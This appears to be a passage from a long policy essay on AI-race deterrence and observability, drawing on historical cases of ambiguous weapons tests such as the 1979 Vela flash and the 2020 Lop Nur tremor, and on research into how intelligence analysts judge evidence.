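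The historical evidence for the one-shot model is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four illustrations, and the best known does not fit the model well. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that private knowledge made the Americans reckless, but the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it knew it was ahead, so ignorance cannot explain most of the buildup.

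Their example of Sputnik, the first satellite, is better. Before October 1957 each superpower knew that the other had a satellite programme, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. The Soviet launch showed the Americans that they were behind. Eisenhower gave the American programme priority again, and after a failed launch in December, an American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. The public demonstration started a race between close rivals, though not a very dangerous one.

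A laboratory game gives some evidence on how people behave when they can see a rival's progress. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback. In the main analysis of 338 people, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind took more risks than those in front. This counts against the hope that a state will relax once it sees that it is well behind. However, the researchers found this pattern only after both of their preregistered hypotheses had failed. Players could also see their opponent's moves in every version of the game, so the experiment can't show whether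 secrecy would have made people more careful.

### Ambiguity or speed

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) takes up the same question for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks. It is a set of papers published by RAND, an American research organisation, with Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The contributors disagree about whether governments should fear the finished technology, the period before it arrives or the speed of the race.

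The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the dangerous one, because governments will know that something important is coming without knowing how far their rivals have got, what they intend or what they would fight over. She draws on Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps frighten another, and argues that states facing this uncertainty assume the worst. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that fast progress would be safer than slow progress, provided that governments can observe indicators such as test scores and the size of training runs.

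Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, by forecasting how a sanction or a blockade might escalate so that rival governments can work from similar expectations. This half of her case is weaker, and two other contributors to the volume give reasons to doubt it. James Fearon argues that no AI could predict whether the United States and China will be at war in a given year, because the outcome depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe. Karl Mueller of RAND thinks that decisions to go to war will be among the hardest things for AGI to predict, partly because there are so few historical examples.

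Kreps's case for speed also depends on speed and openness going together, which they may not. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy, and Kreps concedes that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up alone.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that speed is the danger. He writes that competition already leads companies to cut corners, and that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies used to hold some new models back for months, but by 2025 they were reporting outside tests that lasted days or weeks, though Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change. He also thinks that speed makes war more likely. The Cold War rivals had years to develop shared ideas about deterrence and channels for talking. With AI, the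 balance of power could shift within weeks or months, and a government that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might strike first on incomplete information.

Brundage and Kreps are closer on openness than the titles of their pieces suggest. Brundage wants inspections and advance notice of major model releases, and Kreps wants governments to be able to track progress. Much of their disagreement comes from their forecasts. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so the ambiguous period could last a generation, and shortening it would be worth some risk. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, the ambiguous period is already short, and there is little to gain by shortening it further.

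### What leaders believe

Mueller puts more weight on what leaders expect than on how fast research moves or how powerful the resulting AI is. He thinks an AI race is most likely to lead to war through a preventive attack, which a leader could order because of a false belief. Fearon makes a strong case that AGI will not let a state escape nuclear retaliation. For instance, a country could smuggle warheads past a perfect missile shield, and nobody could rehearse a disarming first strike under realistic conditions. Mueller argues that a frightened government could still attack even if Fearon is right.

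A state can also misjudge who owns a rival's capability. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind that played the board game Go better than any human, as evidence of American state power. American officials who assume that Beijing directs every Chinese company could likewise mistake a company's capability for the state's.

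Mueller therefore advises whichever country is ahead not to oversell what AGI will do, but acknowledges that companies seeking investment have an incentive to oversell it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how such talk could create the race it describes, because a state that races changes what its rival thinks it must do. It also cites a finding that neither China's public rhetoric nor its known investment supports the view that it is racing to AGI. If American leaders believe otherwise and speed up, China may follow.

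Mueller is less pessimistic than this might suggest. Insecure leaders still have to decide that an attack will work and be worth the consequences, and deterrence has prevented many attacks in the past. Chinese leaders might also prefer to let American firms do the expensive research and then copy it, in which case sabotaging those firms would make no sense.

### Uncertainty as a help

Kreps assumes that uncertain states expect the worst. Patell and Guest argue that uncertainty can also restrain a state. They ask how the United States, if it might soon have AI powerful enough to dominate its adversaries, could convince them that it would not do so.

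If adversaries are certain that AI will give the United States the power to dominate them, almost nothing it does can reassure them. Spending money to show good faith fails because an America that planned to dominate would be even more eager to buy time than a restrained one. A public promise works only if breaking it would hurt the United States more than domination would benefit it, and a state that dominated all others would have little to fear from their disapproval. Intentions can also change, so an adversary that trusts today's president may not trust how a president would use so much more power. The proposals that might work are drastic, such as keeping large numbers of American AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction that could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word.

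Real adversaries will be less sure, which makes them easier to reassure. They may doubt that any AI could confer such an advantage, that the United States is about to get it, or that the United States would use it to threaten their survival. In the paper's model, an adversary attacks if the probability of domination, multiplied by the harm domination would do, exceeds the harm of a war now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that domination would be five times as bad as war, so the adversary attacks if it puts the probability of domination above 0.2. If it is certain that the advantage is possible and imminent, the United States must persuade it that the chance of aggression is below 0.2. If it gives each of those two claims a probability of 0.5, the United States only has to persuade it that the chance is below 0.8.

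An impressive demonstration can increase the danger, because it makes a rival's advantage look more achievable and closer without easing doubts about the rival's intentions. Even a gesture of restraint can have the same effect. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons to reassure China, Beijing might conclude that Washington knew of some new capability worth regulating.

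### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal would require rivals to watch each other's progress closely. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) assume that no great power would do nothing while a rival built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task. They expect any state that tried to gain sole control of it to face sabotage, such as cyberattacks on its data centres or, in extreme cases, missile strikes. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying.

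Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say rivals should step in at an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems design their successors without human help. They think a state could use this to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Critics they quote put the United States and China only months apart. If both claims are true, the race is highly decisive and the rivals are close. In the Emery-Xu model, public knowledge is most dangerous under these conditions. MAIM avoids that problem only if the threat to sabotage any project that pulls ahead is believable enough that cutting corners gains nothing.

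Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, doubts that rivals could see enough of each other's progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that outsiders can count chips, computing power and data centres, but that these reveal little about new algorithms, which are mostly hidden. Spies might not report a breakthrough in time, and they would have to watch many laboratories. Spying on a rival's progress can also look like stealing its secrets, which would raise tensions further. Washington might order sabotage after seeing China stockpile chips that were meant for a national cloud service, or it might miss a new type of model altogether. Arnold thinks China can monitor its rival more easily because American laboratories have been careless about security, although Chinese firms' habit of publishing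 their models helps Washington.

Others share his doubt. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrived. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* finds the proposal's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND volume, add that outsiders can barely tell military from civilian AI.

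Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to react, and they see early, limited sabotage as a way to show a rival what will not be tolerated. This answers part of the objection, but the threat of sabotage still gives states a reason to look further from success than they are. Arnold expects such disinformation and calls it rational. States would then stage fewer demonstrations of their best work, and observers would learn less from the ones they saw. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the regime also needs laboratories secure enough to keep models from terrorists but not so secure that rival governments cannot see inside.

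Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps. He takes the case in which America leads, but the logic is the same if the roles are swapped. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will carry out enough sabotage to delay American work by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance of all three. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, and the steps are less independent than the multiplication implies, since China is less likely to attack if it expects America to hit back.

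### Evidence that would bear on the dispute

Several of these disagreements could be investigated empirically, including the one over how decisive the AI race is. If laboratories with less money and computing power often overtake richer ones, luck and ingenuity matter a lot and *m* is low. If the ranking closely follows resources, or if leaders pull further ahead once AI does more of their research, *m* is high, and showing close rivals how close they are becomes riskier. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about imminent human-level AI and cited experts who thought it decades away. That judgement now looks mistaken, although fast progress does not by itself prove that small leads decide races.

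Kreps and Patell and Guest disagree about whether uncertain leaders assume the worst or hold back. Records of governments that considered attacking a rival's weapons programme could help settle this, especially if they show how sure the leaders were at the time. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model of nuclear proliferation by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which the estimated time until a rival finishes its weapon predicts preventive war better than the existence of a programme alone. If that is right, a demonstration is most dangerous when it changes the observer's estimate of the time left.

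Settling the dispute over observability would require comparing what intelligence agencies predicted about a rival's AI with what the rival then released. Arnold's example is R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. This is only one case, but it is worrying because R1 was a commercial product, and a state that feared sabotage would have hidden its work much more carefully.

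## Declassified and documented cases: weapons tests and exercises that were misread or disputed

Governments keep their assessments of rivals' AI secret, so outsiders can't yet check how accurate those assessments were. Older cases are easier to check because archives have opened, participants have talked and scientists have reanalyzed the measurements. In the six cases below, a government detected something that might have been a secret weapons test or the start of an attack, and had to decide what it was. India admitted to one within two days, while scientists still disagree about another after more than forty years.

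### A double flash over the southern ocean, 1979

At about three in the morning local time on 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of light from somewhere in a region 3,000 miles across, which included parts of the South Atlantic and Indian Oceans and the southern tip of Africa. The United States had built the Vela satellites to detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which a 1963 treaty banned. Wright and De Geer, in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, explain that the shock wave of a nuclear explosion briefly hides the hotter fireball and then turns transparent as it cools, so the light peaks twice. The second peak lasts about a hundred times as long as the first. A natural process might match the flash's brightness or timing, but not both.

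Before the Vela incident, the satellites had detected 41 double flashes, and later evidence had confirmed a nuclear explosion every time, according to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006), a collection of papers from a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents. On the day of the incident, President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary that it was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing".

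Vela 6911 carried two light sensors of different sensitivity, and their readings had kept a steady relationship in earlier explosions. This time the relationship held during the first flash but not the second. A source close to the satellite could have caused the mismatch, because the two sensors would not detect it equally well. The satellite was also ten years old and more than two years past its design life.

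Two groups of scientists then reached opposite conclusions. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) describes a group of three experts the CIA consulted, including Richard Garwin, a designer of the hydrogen bomb. In October the three found the signals "consistent with detection of a nuclear explosion" of 1.5 to 2 kilotons. Garwin said he would bet two to one on a test, and suggested that a larger group check whether natural events could have produced the same readings.

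Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, then appointed eight scientists under Jack Ruina, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to a White House *Evening Report* (1979), the panel was somewhat sceptical by 9 November because it had found older signals that resembled a nuclear flash in some respects but had another cause. It concluded in May 1980 that the September signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. It thought a small meteoroid had more likely hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors. Garwin, who had joined the panel, changed his mind. He wrote in *More from a Ruina-panel Member* (2019) that he had seen more evidence by then, including a plot of one sensor against the other in which the event was an outlier.

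The two groups answered different questions. The CIA's experts asked whether the readings fitted an explosion. The White House asked Ruina's panel whether a natural event or an instrument fault could account for them. Both answers could be yes, and neither gives the probability of a test. *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, by Cohen and Burr, reports on a 2019 conference attended by many of the surviving participants. Jerry Mullins, who had analysed South Africa's programme for a US weapons laboratory, recalled asking Ruina in 1985 why the panel had not listed the possible explanations with probabilities that added up to one. According to Mullins, Ruina answered that his job had been to see if there was any explanation other than a bomb. Richard Muller, the panel's youngest member, objected that Ruina was not speaking for the others.

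Much of the scientific dispute was about how often harmless events look like tests, which also decided the worked example of the swarm video. Muller said the panel had learned that signals with two humps were common. Lars-Erik De Geer replied that the satellites had recorded at most a hundred or so unexplained signals, and that none was a good double flash. Two scientists at the research institute SRI International estimated that a pair of meteoroids would produce such a signal once in a billion years. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, put the chance that a single meteoroid had done it below one in a hundred billion. These figures depend on particular models of a collision, and the SRI scientists, who had worked in a hurry, noted that other models were possible. Muller, on the other hand, called the likelihood of a nuclear event "as close to zero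 as it gets".

Little independent evidence of a test turned up in the first months. The US Air Force took several days to send aircraft to look for fallout and found none. Electronic eavesdropping found nothing relevant. New Zealand scientists reported fresh radioactivity in rainwater, then withdrew the finding because their samples had been contaminated. A radio telescope in Puerto Rico had detected a ripple in the upper atmosphere at about the time of the suspected test, and the DIA put the chance of a coincidence at 2 per cent or less. The US Naval Research Laboratory believed that there had been a test but thought the ripple was unrelated.

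Two later findings were harder to dismiss. Sheep slaughtered in Melbourne in November 1979 had iodine-131, a product of nuclear fission, in their thyroid glands. The Naval Research Laboratory analysed underwater sound recordings and traced a signal to shallow water near the Prince Edward Islands, south of South Africa. Its 300-page study was not ready until June 1980, after the panel had reported.

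Members of the panel did not take this kind of evidence seriously. Luis Alvarez, a Nobel laureate, wrote that they had been shown data from "a wild assemblage of sensors" and had quickly discarded it. Wolfgang Panofsky, another physicist on the panel, dismissed the sheep data because he had seen an unshielded radiation detector in the laboratory that tested the animals. But the thyroids were measured with a different detector, which sat behind four inches of lead. Garwin, however, had a fair complaint that the DIA's representative would have counted any stray data as support for an explosion, whichever way it pointed.

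Each camp also suspected the other of bias. Carter had overseen the signing of a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel six months earlier, and American law would have required sanctions against Israel if it had tested a bomb. Washington was also negotiating with South Africa over its nuclear programme. Jack Varona, a senior DIA official, called the panel's report a whitewash "due to political considerations" (Martin, 1980, *Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) Analysis of Data Relevant to 22 September 1979*). Leonard Weiss, a Senate aide, said a State Department official had warned him that his reputation would be destroyed if he kept calling the event a test. Garwin insisted that he and the panel members he knew would have resigned rather than slant their findings. Muller thought the intelligence agencies were guilty of confirmation bias.

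John Despres, then a CIA official, gave the most convincing account of the politics. He said nobody needed to apply pressure, because the government would have wanted far more proof before acting than its intelligence could supply, which was convenient for everyone. This would explain how honest scientists could produce a result that suited the White House, since the panel only needed to keep the question open.

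The Carter administration told close allies within days, told the public nothing until the story leaked in late October, and planned for several contingencies. In January 1980 senior officials agreed that they did not know what had happened, and the State Department soon resumed its nuclear talks with South Africa. On 27 February Carter wrote in his diary of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb, but his administration never said so in public.

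Officials had even less evidence about who might have done it. They suspected South Africa first, largely because satellites had found a test site there in 1977 and few diplomats knew much about Israel's secret programme. Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on nuclear proliferation, told members of Congress that the evidence against the two countries was equal, "i.e., none". American specialists later doubted that South Africa had enough enriched uranium for a test.

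Later analysis has strengthened the case for an explosion. Wright and De Geer found that debris from a meteoroid would mostly have flown out of the sensors' field of view. They also found that the two sensors' readings had diverged in the same way during a French nuclear test in 1974, though later in the flash. The panel had compared the 1979 event with 12 earlier explosions, but the plots for those explosions stopped where this divergence usually begins. In a companion article, De Geer and Wright (2018) concluded that the iodine in the sheep and the underwater sounds were both consistent with a small test in the southern Indian Ocean. The abstract of *On the Effects of a Nuclear Explosion on Stratospheric Ozone* (2022) describes a shock wave's trace in satellite data on the ozone layer, but that work assumes a test took place.

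A test, probably by Israel, now seems the more likely explanation. But the Naval Research Laboratory's study was still classified when the participants met in 2019, and neither Israel nor South Africa has admitted involvement. At the conference, a former official asked whether anyone knew something that would settle the question, and nobody answered.

Press (1980), in *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*, found it reassuring that if the satellite had failed, it had "failed safe" by raising a false alarm instead of missing a test. He advised the CIA to keep its detection thresholds low. His argument applies to sensor errors, but not to errors in interpreting what sensors detect. If Israel did test a bomb, the satellite worked as intended and officials in Washington misjudged the signal.

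### A tremor near Lop Nur, 2020

Washington had the opposite incentive when a similar dispute began in 2026. On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had held a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled the blast by "decoupling", or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that Washington had never before directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the 1996 test-ban treaty. Both countries have signed the treaty but not ratified it.

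On 17 February another American official gave details of a magnitude 2.75 tremor at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time near the Lop Nur test site in western China. The organisation that monitors the test ban confirmed the same day that its instruments had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart. It said its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, but these events were "far below that level", so it could not judge their cause with confidence (CTBTO, 2026).

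Eleven days earlier the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, had said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the change hard to explain and wonders whether American officials had been in touch with Floyd's staff in the meantime. The two statements don't contradict each other, since a network can record a tremor that doesn't look like a test. But most people who read only the first would have concluded that the instruments had recorded nothing.

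NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal at the time of the alleged test. Its compression waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as they often are after an explosion. But small earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded them, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Osugi reports that the station was in Kazakhstan and that NORSAR put the equivalent yield at 3 to 15 tonnes. The coordinates Floyd published are more than a hundred kilometres from the test site, although locations for such faint events are imprecise.

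The small yield does not clear China, because decoupling makes explosions look smaller. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that decoupling in rock reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A signal of 3 to 15 tonnes could come from a decoupled explosion of roughly 60 to 600 tonnes. In salt, the factor can reach 70. Experts disagree on which factor applies. Liang writes that China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite or other rock, while Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, think the site's salt lake makes it suitable for decoupling.

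Rodgers and Bermudez also compared commercial satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. China could have used another part of the site, or a tunnel test might have left nothing visible. All the public evidence is hard to interpret because a small, carefully hidden test and a minor earthquake in the desert would both produce a faint, ambiguous tremor and no change in the images.

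If there was a nuclear explosion, it may not have been a deliberate breach. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that Chinese engineers might have run a safety experiment that was meant to produce no nuclear yield but did. The same thing happened in an American safety test in 1957, which unexpectedly released the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT. If the Chinese explosion was also an accident, Washington mistook the tremor it caused for evidence of a deliberate policy.

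China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and a "fabrication of pretexts" for the United States to resume its own tests. Like Washington, Beijing relied on context to interpret its rival's actions. In October 2025 President Trump had announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned the announcement immediately before he accused China. The suspicion is reasonable, but Beijing had reason to voice it whether or not it had tested. American concern about Lop Nur also predates Trump's announcement. In 2019 the State Department said that China had probably carried out several experiments related to nuclear weapons in 2018.

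In August 1997 the Washington Times suggested that a tremor might have been a Russian bomb test at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. Nilsen (1997) reported that a US Air Force study found the tremor was most likely a small earthquake under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site. Analysts watch the ground near test sites much more closely than elsewhere, so small earthquakes there attract more suspicion.

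Rodgers and Bermudez acknowledge that the American case may rest on secret intelligence. They also suggest that experiments in Nevada between 2021 and 2023, which used conventional explosives to study what a muffled test looks like, may have helped American analysts reinterpret the old data. Nobody outside the government can check this, and no one has announced finding radioactive particles. The public evidence doesn't justify DiNanno's certainty, though he may be right.

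### The exercise Able Archer 83

In November 1983 officers of NATO, the Western military alliance, rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, working from headquarters and sending messages without using missiles. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) describes a scenario in which Soviet troops cross into West Germany and use chemical weapons, and NATO eventually launches nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe. Tensions were already high. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and a senior officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that everything had pointed to a spy plane. The United States was also about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe.

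According to the war-scare reading of Able Archer, Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real surprise attack and considered striking first. Its best support is a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which the National Security Archive (2015) obtained after a 12-year effort. The board concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". In an account that the National Security Archive later published, Leonard Perroots, an American general involved in the exercise, reported that intercepted signals had shown the Soviet 4th Air Army preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The exercise also had at least four features that earlier ones had lacked (National Security Archive, 2013), which weakens the argument that it was too routine to frighten anyone.

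Miles uses Warsaw Pact archives to dispute that there was a war scare. Much of the case for one depends on RYaN, a Soviet intelligence programme for detecting preparations for a surprise attack. Miles found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983 and nowhere near working, and that Warsaw Pact officials watched the exercise calmly. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, the KGB chief who later became Soviet leader, told his East German counterpart that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war" (Miles). He said this more than two years before the exercise, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in November 1983. In June 1983 he warned an American visitor that war might come through miscalculation.

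Both sides may be right about the facts. Soviet air commanders could have loaded weapons as a precaution while the leaders in Moscow saw no sign of an attack. The alert shows what some units did, and the archives Miles used show what intelligence officers and party officials wrote, but neither directly shows what the few men who could have ordered a strike believed. Miles argues persuasively that nobody has found evidence that they discussed one. Without Soviet military records on the alert, it is harder to know how a further shock would have affected them.

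Perroots did not know why the Soviets had gone on alert, and he decided not to raise the alert level of American forces in response. The presidential board commended him for avoiding an escalation, according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"*. His decision was sound whether the Soviets were frightened or only being careful, because an American alert would have added to their fear or given them a reason for it.

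The American government has also changed its account more than once. The CIA played down the danger in 1984. Perroots wrote a letter of protest in 1989, which led to the board's investigation and its much more alarming report. More recently, the State Department removed records about the war scare from its published official history, after a court had upheld the CIA's refusal to release one of them. The National Security Archive says this is the first known case of the department withdrawing documents it had already declassified and published in that series. Historians also disagree on the dates of the exercise. A letter to the journal *Survival*, reproduced in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), corrects an earlier article that had the exercise starting on 2 November.

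### A research rocket from Norway, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the island of Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was larger than Norway's earlier rockets and climbed to more than 1,400 kilometres. Radar operators at Olenegorsk, in north-western Russia, saw what looked like a multistage missile rising from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American submarines patrolled. Russian planners had considered one case in which an enemy might start a nuclear war with a single missile, which was to explode a warhead high above the country and blind its radars before the main attack arrived.

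Norway had told Russia and other governments about the launch several weeks earlier. The notice did not reach the radar operators, so they judged the rocket only by its speed and path. Their warning went up the chain of command to President Boris Yeltsin, and officers activated the briefcase from which he could have authorised a nuclear strike. Within minutes the operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It came down near the Arctic islands of Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch.

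Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Many later accounts treat the incident as the closest Russia has come to launching its missiles by mistake. Others, including Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet arms negotiator, thought the danger had been exaggerated. The warning system had raised an alarm, then cancelled it after collecting more data, as its designers intended. Yeltsin, whose army was suffering heavy losses in Chechnya, may also have liked to be seen in command of a great power's weapons. Nobody disputes what the rocket was, but no independent evidence shows how seriously he took the alarm.

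The failure was administrative. One part of the Russian government knew about the launch, but the information had not reached the people who needed it. Hu Jintao may also have been uninformed about the J-20 test flight.

### China's glide vehicle, 2021

In October 2021 the Financial Times reported that China had sent a nuclear-capable hypersonic glide vehicle around the world that summer. Such vehicles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way down. A rocket had carried this one into low orbit, and it had then descended towards a target in China, missing by about two dozen miles. China's foreign ministry said that this had been a routine test of reusable spacecraft technology.

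The explanation was at least plausible, because reusable spacecraft and glide vehicles face many of the same problems, including extreme heat and the need to steer at high speed. China had also flown a reusable craft that July and announced it at the time. The ministry may therefore have been describing that flight rather than the test the newspaper had reported.

How the flight ended is the best clue to whether China tested a weapon or a reusable spacecraft, because only the spacecraft would need to land intact. In its 2022 report on China's armed forces, the Pentagon dated the test to 27 July 2021 and said that the glide vehicle flew about 40,000 kilometres in more than 100 minutes and came close to striking its target. Most Western analysts accept this account, but they have to rely on the Pentagon for how the flight ended, because the tracking data are secret and China still says it tested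 a spacecraft.

General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, said the Chinese test was "very close" to a Sputnik moment. Other specialists were less alarmed, even when they agreed about what the vehicle did. The Soviet Union had fielded an orbital weapon of this general kind in the late 1960s, and the United States already had no defence against a large Chinese missile attack. These specialists thought China probably wanted a way around American missile defences, which mainly face north.

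It is hard to tell whether the test was a signal, a routine trial or an accidental disclosure. Beijing never announced it, but Chinese officials must have expected American satellites to see the rocket launch and track what followed. They may have been content for Washington to know as long as the public did not. Once the Financial Times published the story, American officials had to react in front of voters and Congress.

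### India's stray missile, 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, a supersonic missile flew from India into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside the border. It damaged property but killed nobody. Pakistan's air force tracked it on radar, but the flight lasted less than seven minutes, about four of them over Pakistan, which left almost no time to work out what it was. Pakistani officers could not have known during the flight whether it carried a warhead.

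Pakistan's military announced the incident the next day and demanded an explanation. On 11 March, India said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused it to fire a missile accidentally, and called the incident deeply regrettable. Until then, Pakistan had reason to wonder whether India was testing Pakistan's air defences or somebody had launched the missile without permission. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and they have fought several wars with each other.

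The circumstances suggested an accident from the beginning. India had fired one unarmed missile at no particular target, and its forces were not preparing for war. Its admission was further strong evidence, because no government wants to tell the world that it cannot control its missiles. If India had meant to intimidate Pakistan, it would have chosen a more flattering story. In Jervis's terms, an embarrassing confession comes close to an index, a sign that is hard to fake, though a government might still confess to a small mistake to hide a worse one.

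India's account later changed. In August 2022 its air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures, so the cause was human error at least as much as a technical malfunction. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation but never got one, and complained that India had not warned it as soon as the missile went astray. Still, the central question of whether India had meant to fire was effectively answered within two days, and Pakistan did not retaliate in the meantime.

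### What decided the readings

The sensors worked well in most of these cases. Russian radars tracked the Norwegian rocket accurately, Pakistan followed the Indian missile, and the seismic stations did record something in June 2020. Observers usually disagreed about what a correct reading meant and used other information to decide, such as a letter from Norway that had gone to the wrong office, whether South Africa had the uranium, or the absence of Indian troop movements. An agency can gain more from a well-kept file on a rival's habits than from a more sensitive instrument. But this background knowledge can also mislead, as when American officials suspected South Africa first because they knew more about its programme.

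Cases were resolved quickly when the government responsible gave an account that others could check and that it had no reason to invent. Norway could show the scientists, the rocket and the notice it had sent. India's account was believable because it was embarrassing. A denial is much weaker evidence, because innocent and guilty governments both issue them. South Africa denied any part in the 1979 flash and China denied conducting a test in 2020, but neither denial changed the minds of those who had already formed a view.

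The Carter administration would have found it awkward to confirm a test, while the Trump administration could use one as a reason to resume US testing. These incentives don't settle what happened in either case. Anyone judging such a finding could ask whether the same officials would have accepted the same evidence for a less convenient conclusion. A government would need a good technical reason to accuse China based on one faint signal from one station but not accuse Israel based on a double flash that looked unmistakable. The classified files may contain such a reason.

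These six cases can't show how often governments misread demonstrations. Historians write about them because they were frightening or unresolved, and have little reason to write about a test that foreign analysts quickly identified correctly. The selection also favours American mistakes and successes, since the United States has declassified more than most countries. Washington was the main observer in three of the cases, Moscow in two and Islamabad in one. Beijing was not the main observer in any. Its response to the 2026 accusation is the only direct evidence here of how it reads Washington, and that response was a public statement that Chinese officials had reasons to make whatever they privately believed.

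These events also differ physically from most demonstrations of AI. Fallout, seismic waves and underwater sound reach foreign instruments whether or not the tester wants them to, and De Geer and Wright could still work with the sheep data nearly forty years later. If a company tests a dangerous model inside its own data centre, the evidence consists mostly of logs that the company controls and could delete. Outsiders might notice heavy electricity use, but they could not infer from it what the model had learned to do. Once a developer publishes a model's files, anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model again and test it for as long as they like, which is impossible with the flash of 1979.

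## Studies of intelligence analysts: how the judgement is made and how well

Famous cases can't show how well governments routinely interpret rivals, so researchers have studied intelligence analysts, the officials who piece together satellite images, intercepted messages, spies' reports and foreign news. Some researchers have reviewed thousands of old assessments, and others have given working analysts problems with known answers.

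### Four common errors

Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. He took psychologists' experiments on how people judge incomplete and ambiguous information and explained what they meant for intelligence work. Several of the errors he described affect how analysts interpret a demonstration.

Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival reasons as one's own government would. In September 1962 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, largely because the risk looked too great and the Soviets had never done anything like it. An American spy plane photographed the missiles less than a month later.

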